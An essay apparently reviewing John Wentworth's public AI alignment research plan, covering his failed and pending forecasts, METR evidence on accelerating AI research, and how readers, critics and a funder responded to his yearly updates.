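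The schedule for the theory is more of a problem. The three years from 2021 ended in late 2024. A year later, Wentworth and Lorell described natural latents as a major foothold and said they still had to find the next one. If the practical work takes another five years from the end of 2025, the plan will finish at the end of 2030 at the earliest, unless much of that work overlaps with the theory. In 2022, when theory was going faster than he expected and practice slower, Wentworth noted that this can mean a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, but he thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

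The deadline for the five-year paradigm forecast is this month. Wentworth gave up on the strong version, in which the whole field changes, two years before that deadline. The weaker version, that he would have a workable paradigm himself whether or not anyone else joined, has also failed, though less badly. One way he expected to get there was through his "thermometer of abstraction", which he still doesn't have. The closest thing to it is the neuron research of 2026, which came from other groups and doesn't use his theory.

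Training models, testing them and fixing what goes wrong could be called a paradigm for alignment, and it has done fairly well so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. But evhub is still very worried about future models, which The Plan is meant to address.

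### The AI winter that didn't come

At the end of 2024, people were excited about OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wentworth thought the key question was whether such models would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves autonomously and in general ways. His median guess was that they wouldn't, though he wasn't very confident. If they didn't, he thought AGI was probably about ten years away and an AI winter, a slump in interest and investment, was likely within the next year or so. If they did, he thought criticality was probably two to three years away.

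Around 2014, Wentworth had already predicted an AI winter, telling a professor that the deep learning boom would fade like earlier ones. He thinks this was basically correct until transformers arrived.

No winter came this time either. The nearest thing to one was a change of mood in the second half of 2025, when, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), people expected AI to take even longer to transform the world than they had before reasoning models. The mood soon reversed, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an explosion in AI revenue among the reasons. Because Wentworth's forecast was conditional, the result could mean that he was wrong either about the winter or about the excitement being overblown.

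The evidence increasingly favors the second reading. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model is likely to complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update adds much longer tasks and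 finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that takes judgment than at coding.

The more direct evidence on self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding that capabilities there are now advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

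Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labor to double the pace of AI progress. The speedup would have to be much more than twofold, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Her rough model gives a speedup of four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten times by now, because each new improvement is harder to find. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

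A tenfold speedup would give Wentworth and Lorell well over the three- to fourfold gain they wanted, but only if it applied to their kind of theory as well as to AI engineering.

AI hasn't reached criticality yet, but the period Wentworth gave for the fast scenario runs until the end of 2027. So far, his median guess looks wrong and his alternative roughly on schedule. His original AGI range of 2031–2036 also looks late. A reader of the 2025 update asked how his timelines had changed and suggested a middle estimate of about five years to criticality. Wentworth didn't reply in the thread.

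### When would he change course?

Since 2021 Wentworth has held that timelines barely matter to his strategy until AGI is 18 to 24 months away. He estimates that he could "slap something together" from the best theory available in under 12 months, and the rest is a margin for delays and a little testing. Until then, he argues, even partial progress on the basic theory is worth more than anything else he could do, because it improves whatever people build at the end. In 2021 he said that if AGI were two years away, he would spend a few more months making his algorithms efficient and then concentrate on applying them to interpretability.

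This rule is sensible for someone who knows when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't cover the case where AGI might be two years away or ten. At the end of 2024, Wentworth's fast scenario was two to three years off, right at the threshold. By the end of 2025 it was one to two years off, but the year-end update describes a "very exploratory" search for the next piece of theory. He could defend this if he thought the fast scenario unlikely enough, but he has never given a probability for it.

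The estimate of under 12 months also looks optimistic. The image editor he and Lorell rushed to build was a far easier job, and it failed, though they might have more help in a real emergency.

By 2024 his view of the fast scenario had changed. He wrote that any good outcome in it would probably require AIs to do much of the alignment research, and he has always expected human understanding to limit that research. If he is right, theory is worth doing on either timeline, which justifies his choice better than the 18–24 month rule does.

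METR's latest tests give this some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As long as models have these weaknesses, people will have to judge the alignment research that AIs produce. Wentworth's theory could help them, but in the fast scenario he has little time left to make it usable.

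## How did readers respond to a research plan revised in public?

Most readers who reviewed the yearly posts were glad that Wentworth published a plan and kept revisiting it, but they had more doubts about his progress. Progress is hard to judge because Wentworth doesn't treat the plan as a list of steps to carry out.

### A plan as a prediction

Wentworth explained his approach in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, published in October 2022. He gives the example of a high-school student who wants to become a doctor. The student can follow a plan of getting into college, then getting into medical school, then finishing a residency. Plenty of people have done this, and at each stage the student only has to work on reaching the next one.

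Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't plan like that. Nobody had built one, the existing theories didn't work, and the first attempts had failed because of wrong assumptions that were hard to identify. About the only safe prediction was surprises. In that position, Wentworth would have sketched several routes and worked on the problems they shared. He would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from weird materials, and looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Whenever he got a strange result, he would have worked out exactly which variables he had to control to reproduce it. This might have led him to high-purity silicon and dopants (impurities added on purpose), or to the surfaces between different materials, which turned out to be crucial.

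Wentworth's "mainline plan" is only the route he thinks most likely. He puts his effort into the robust bottlenecks, because a problem that blocks many of the routes he has thought of will probably also block the ones he hasn't. The amplifier example is slightly convenient, since he already knew the answer when he chose the strategy. One LessWrong reviewer said the post had strongly influenced how they thought about plans, but found it a bit vague and wanted more examples.

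Wentworth had a test case within a year of The Plan, when he stopped aiming only for human values and briefly favored corrigibility. His research barely changed. He cared slightly less about what kind of mathematical object human values are and slightly more about the algorithms minds use to pursue their values, and he continued his work on abstraction.

### Which actions a plan may rely on

In the comments on the 2022 update, a reader asked whether Wentworth still meant to work out the theory of agency and then train an aligned AGI unilaterally. Wentworth replied that people often achieve nothing because they make plans for a "we" that will never follow them. He said they end up promoting the plan symbolically while nobody carries it out.

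Wentworth's rule is that a plan may rely only on actions the planner can take alone and on things other people will predictably do anyway. For example, he could write a paper and hope that complex-systems researchers would find the problem irresistible, but he couldn't assume that a big AI company would become well run and cooperative. He expected the companies to follow whatever ideas were popular, and thought he could influence those ideas a little by training people or by pointing out that several lines of research were converging.

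The rule guards against wishful thinking, but the planner can still be wrong about what other people will do. Wentworth expected the field to converge on his problem, but it didn't. He was also disappointed in the people he hoped to attract with his writing. The following year he told a funder that the number who had usefully built on his technical work was "close to zero".

A reader of the 2021 post had noticed a related gap. Even if someone solved alignment in time, the inventor of AGI might never hear of the solution or might not believe in it. The reader also wanted Wentworth to allow time for adversarial testing and for engineering the solution into a real system.

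### What readers liked

LessWrong's moderators featured the 2021 post. They wrote that few people try to solve the whole alignment problem and even fewer write up their plans clearly, and they asked for more posts like it. A reviewer of *The Plan* felt able to pursue the plan personally and make some progress, which the reviewer called "a shockingly high bar" for a plan to solve alignment. The reviewer gave the post +9, which means "extremely important" in the *voting results for the 2022 review*. Another reviewer gave the 2022 update +4, for "important", and thought the field had been "sorely lacking" someone who worked full-time on an approach they felt optimistic about and wrote about it every year.

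A few other researchers were publishing plans too. In January 2022, a month after The Plan, *New year, new research agenda post* set out a "plan A" of understanding what people want well enough to write down a principled way of modeling human preferences. It links to The Plan and includes thanks to Wentworth for feedback, but that doesn't mean The Plan prompted it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, posted a review of his 2022 work and his plans for 2023 about two weeks after Wentworth's 2022 update.

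The scores of Wentworth's updates have fallen every year, from 240 points for 2022 to 153 for 2023, 123 for 2024 and 96 for 2025. This is only weak evidence that the posts or the research got worse, because older posts have had longer to collect votes and the yearly updates have become less novel. Scores also mostly reflect how much readers enjoyed or approved of a post, and few readers can check the mathematics. The moderator who featured the 2022 update called it one of the most hopeful things they had read recently, mainly because the field seemed to be converging, but added that they weren't an alignment researcher and didn't have much confidence in their own assessment.

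LessWrong's annual review is a somewhat better measure, because users vote on posts more than a year after publication and each post needs at least one written review. *2019 review voting results* reported little correlation between these votes and the ordinary scores two years running. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reported that 238 people voted and that The Plan came 22nd out of 149 posts. The Telephone Theorem, which The Plan gave as an example of the progress Wentworth had in mind, came 105th. Readers seem to have been much more excited by the plan than by the mathematics it depended on.

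His odds also reached people outside LessWrong. *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), an episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, introduced him as someone who thought we could align AI in 10–15 years with better than even odds. The 10–15 years was originally his guess for when AGI would arrive, not for how long the plan would take.

### What the critics added

Probably the most useful exchange was with Scott Garrabrant, who worked on the theory of agents at MIRI. Wentworth had blamed MIRI's slow progress partly on its narrow focus on designing AI. Garrabrant thought MIRI had sought a general theory all along. He argued that its researchers studied agents made of proof systems because they could prove things about them, not because they expected real AI to look like that. He told Wentworth to give MIRI's lack of progress at least as much weight as if MIRI had spent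 half as long on Wentworth's exact problem. He didn't consider this a large correction, since over the previous decade MIRI had averaged only about four researchers on the topic whose progress outsiders could follow.

Wentworth agreed, and added that a large part of his 50% forecast came from other people's work, with MIRI's team at the top of the list. He hadn't emphasized this in the post, so anyone who read only the post could easily have thought the figure reflected confidence in his own research. The comments made it much clearer why his later loss of faith in the field mattered so much.

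Four years later, a commenter challenged Wentworth by citing the three- to fourfold gain in productivity that he and Lorell had said they needed. The commenter agreed with working on robust bottlenecks and with choosing abstraction, but didn't see much progress compared with how close the pair seemed to think they were. The commenter admitted to not having followed the details since summer 2024, and asked for concrete plans or evidence that the work would help people point an AI at a goal.

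Another critic guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, so the two were unlikely to be close to a definitive theory. The critic could be persuaded to lower the figure to 1,000, but probably not to 100. The same critic thought Wentworth was very likely among the top ten people for publicly displayed understanding of alignment, which is compatible with his being far from solving it.

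### What a funder still had to ask

Despite the yearly posts, a sympathetic funder found the research hard to evaluate. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a published conversation with an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, where Wentworth had applied for a grant. The evaluator liked much of his past work but felt he hadn't written much about his current central agenda, and wanted to understand it at least broadly before finishing the evaluation.

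The evaluator had to ask what the main result meant, when its conditions would hold in real life, and how any of it would help stop AI from killing everyone. One of Wentworth's examples was the typical genome of oak trees, which you can estimate from a small sample of oaks. If a medieval thinker believed that a mysterious essence of oak-ness explained everything oaks have in common, that essence would have to include the genome, even though the thinker had never heard of genes.

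The evaluator offered a counterexample. Suppose Wentworth carved his Social Security number into two oaks. You could leave out any one tree and still find the number on another, so it would seem to be part of the essence of an oak too. Wentworth answered that the test should let you leave out more than one tree, which excludes the number. But if he carved it into enough of all the oaks that ever exist, it would become part of the natural concept of an oak, so people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world. The example also shows that someone applying the theory has to decide how much of the data the test should leave out.

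They also disagreed about how Wentworth should check his work. He wanted to build rough products that did things nobody else could do, because he had written a great deal and fewer than half a dozen people had usefully identified technical problems in it. The evaluator thought six people was a fairly decent number, and wasn't sure that quantum mechanics or relativity had needed more. The evaluator also thought people working on questions like these rarely reach well-justified beliefs without arguing in public.

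Wentworth worried that his results would be dangerous to share in exactly the cases where they were most useful, which gave him another reason to hold back. In 2021 he had told a reader that he had considered keeping the work on abstraction secret, but that publishing it seemed clearly better on balance.

Some readers of the conversation sided with Wentworth. One thought a researcher like him shouldn't have to justify his work to earn an income, because that would lead him to look for ideas he could explain instead of ideas he believed in. Another thought funders needed to allow for deep, private work. Wentworth said the discussion had been about how he and Lorell could stay in touch with reality, not about conditions for a grant. A more skeptical reader couldn't connect the work to anything real, and pointed to other groups that had already found concepts such as "truth-telling" and "Arabic"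 inside actual language models.

Later events mostly support the evaluator. The failed image editor seems to have been the kind of product Wentworth had in mind, and he and Lorell learned very little from it. But readers found the broken step in the pair's 2025 proof.

### What would count against the plan?

Wentworth published dates and probabilities, so readers can see which forecasts failed. It is harder to say what evidence would show that he chose the wrong bottleneck. If he changes the target or the route and keeps working on abstraction, he can take this as a sign that abstraction was a robust choice, but readers would see much the same pattern if he were simply attached to it.

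The best defense of Wentworth's focus on abstraction is that he argued for it from several directions. *The Plan − 2023 Version* covers interpretability, the theory of agents, and metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy better. Some people think metaphilosophy is the main obstacle to alignment, because humans are so bad at working out what they want. For example, someone might reward an AI for providing something they believe they love, when it actually makes them miserable. Wentworth guesses that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts, so a theory of abstraction could solve much of metaphilosophy. Even if he is right about that share, a person with a perfect definition of happiness would still have to decide how much of it to trade for other things.

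However, all three routes come from Wentworth's own list. He discusses approaches that seem not to need a theory of abstraction, such as training with feedback and fixing problems as they appear, under the heading "Bad Ideas". In the 2025 update, he says abstraction blocks plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed". A reader with more faith in ordinary training will therefore see abstraction as a much less robust bottleneck.

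Wentworth did offer one test that outsiders could apply. He wrote in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* that if a bottleneck is robust, more people should converge on it as they make progress on different agendas. For a while they seemed to, and the funding evaluator's first rough summary of his research was that he was working on the same thing as "everyone else these days". When the field later turned to other problems, he blamed its incentives. But if incentives decide what people work on, neither the field's earlier interest in abstraction nor its later departure is much evidence of whether abstraction is a robust bottleneck. He could still give more weight to the few theorists whose judgment he trusts, but the test would then depend much more on his own judgment.

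Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a similar reason for wanting AI companies to publish plans. In December 2022, the same month as Wentworth's first update, their MIRI colleague Rob wrote up their challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind. OpenAI had just published its approach, which was roughly to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported the decision to publish it. Yudkowsky had the impression that the other two companies had no plan, not even a secret one. One commenter thought it more likely that the companies had done plenty of thinking but lacked an agreed view or a clear document.

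Like Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect events to follow a plan. They were happy for companies to publish plans that had several branches and were vague about sensitive details. They wanted each company to list its crucial assumptions in one place, so that people could spot contradictions and the company could change its policies when an assumption proved wrong. Wentworth makes it clear how much he relies on abstraction. He is less clear about what he would change if that assumption failed, because his approach is designed to keep his work the same when the route changes. He has said how close AGI would have to be for him to switch strategy. Readers would benefit just as much from knowing what result would persuade him to stop working on abstraction.
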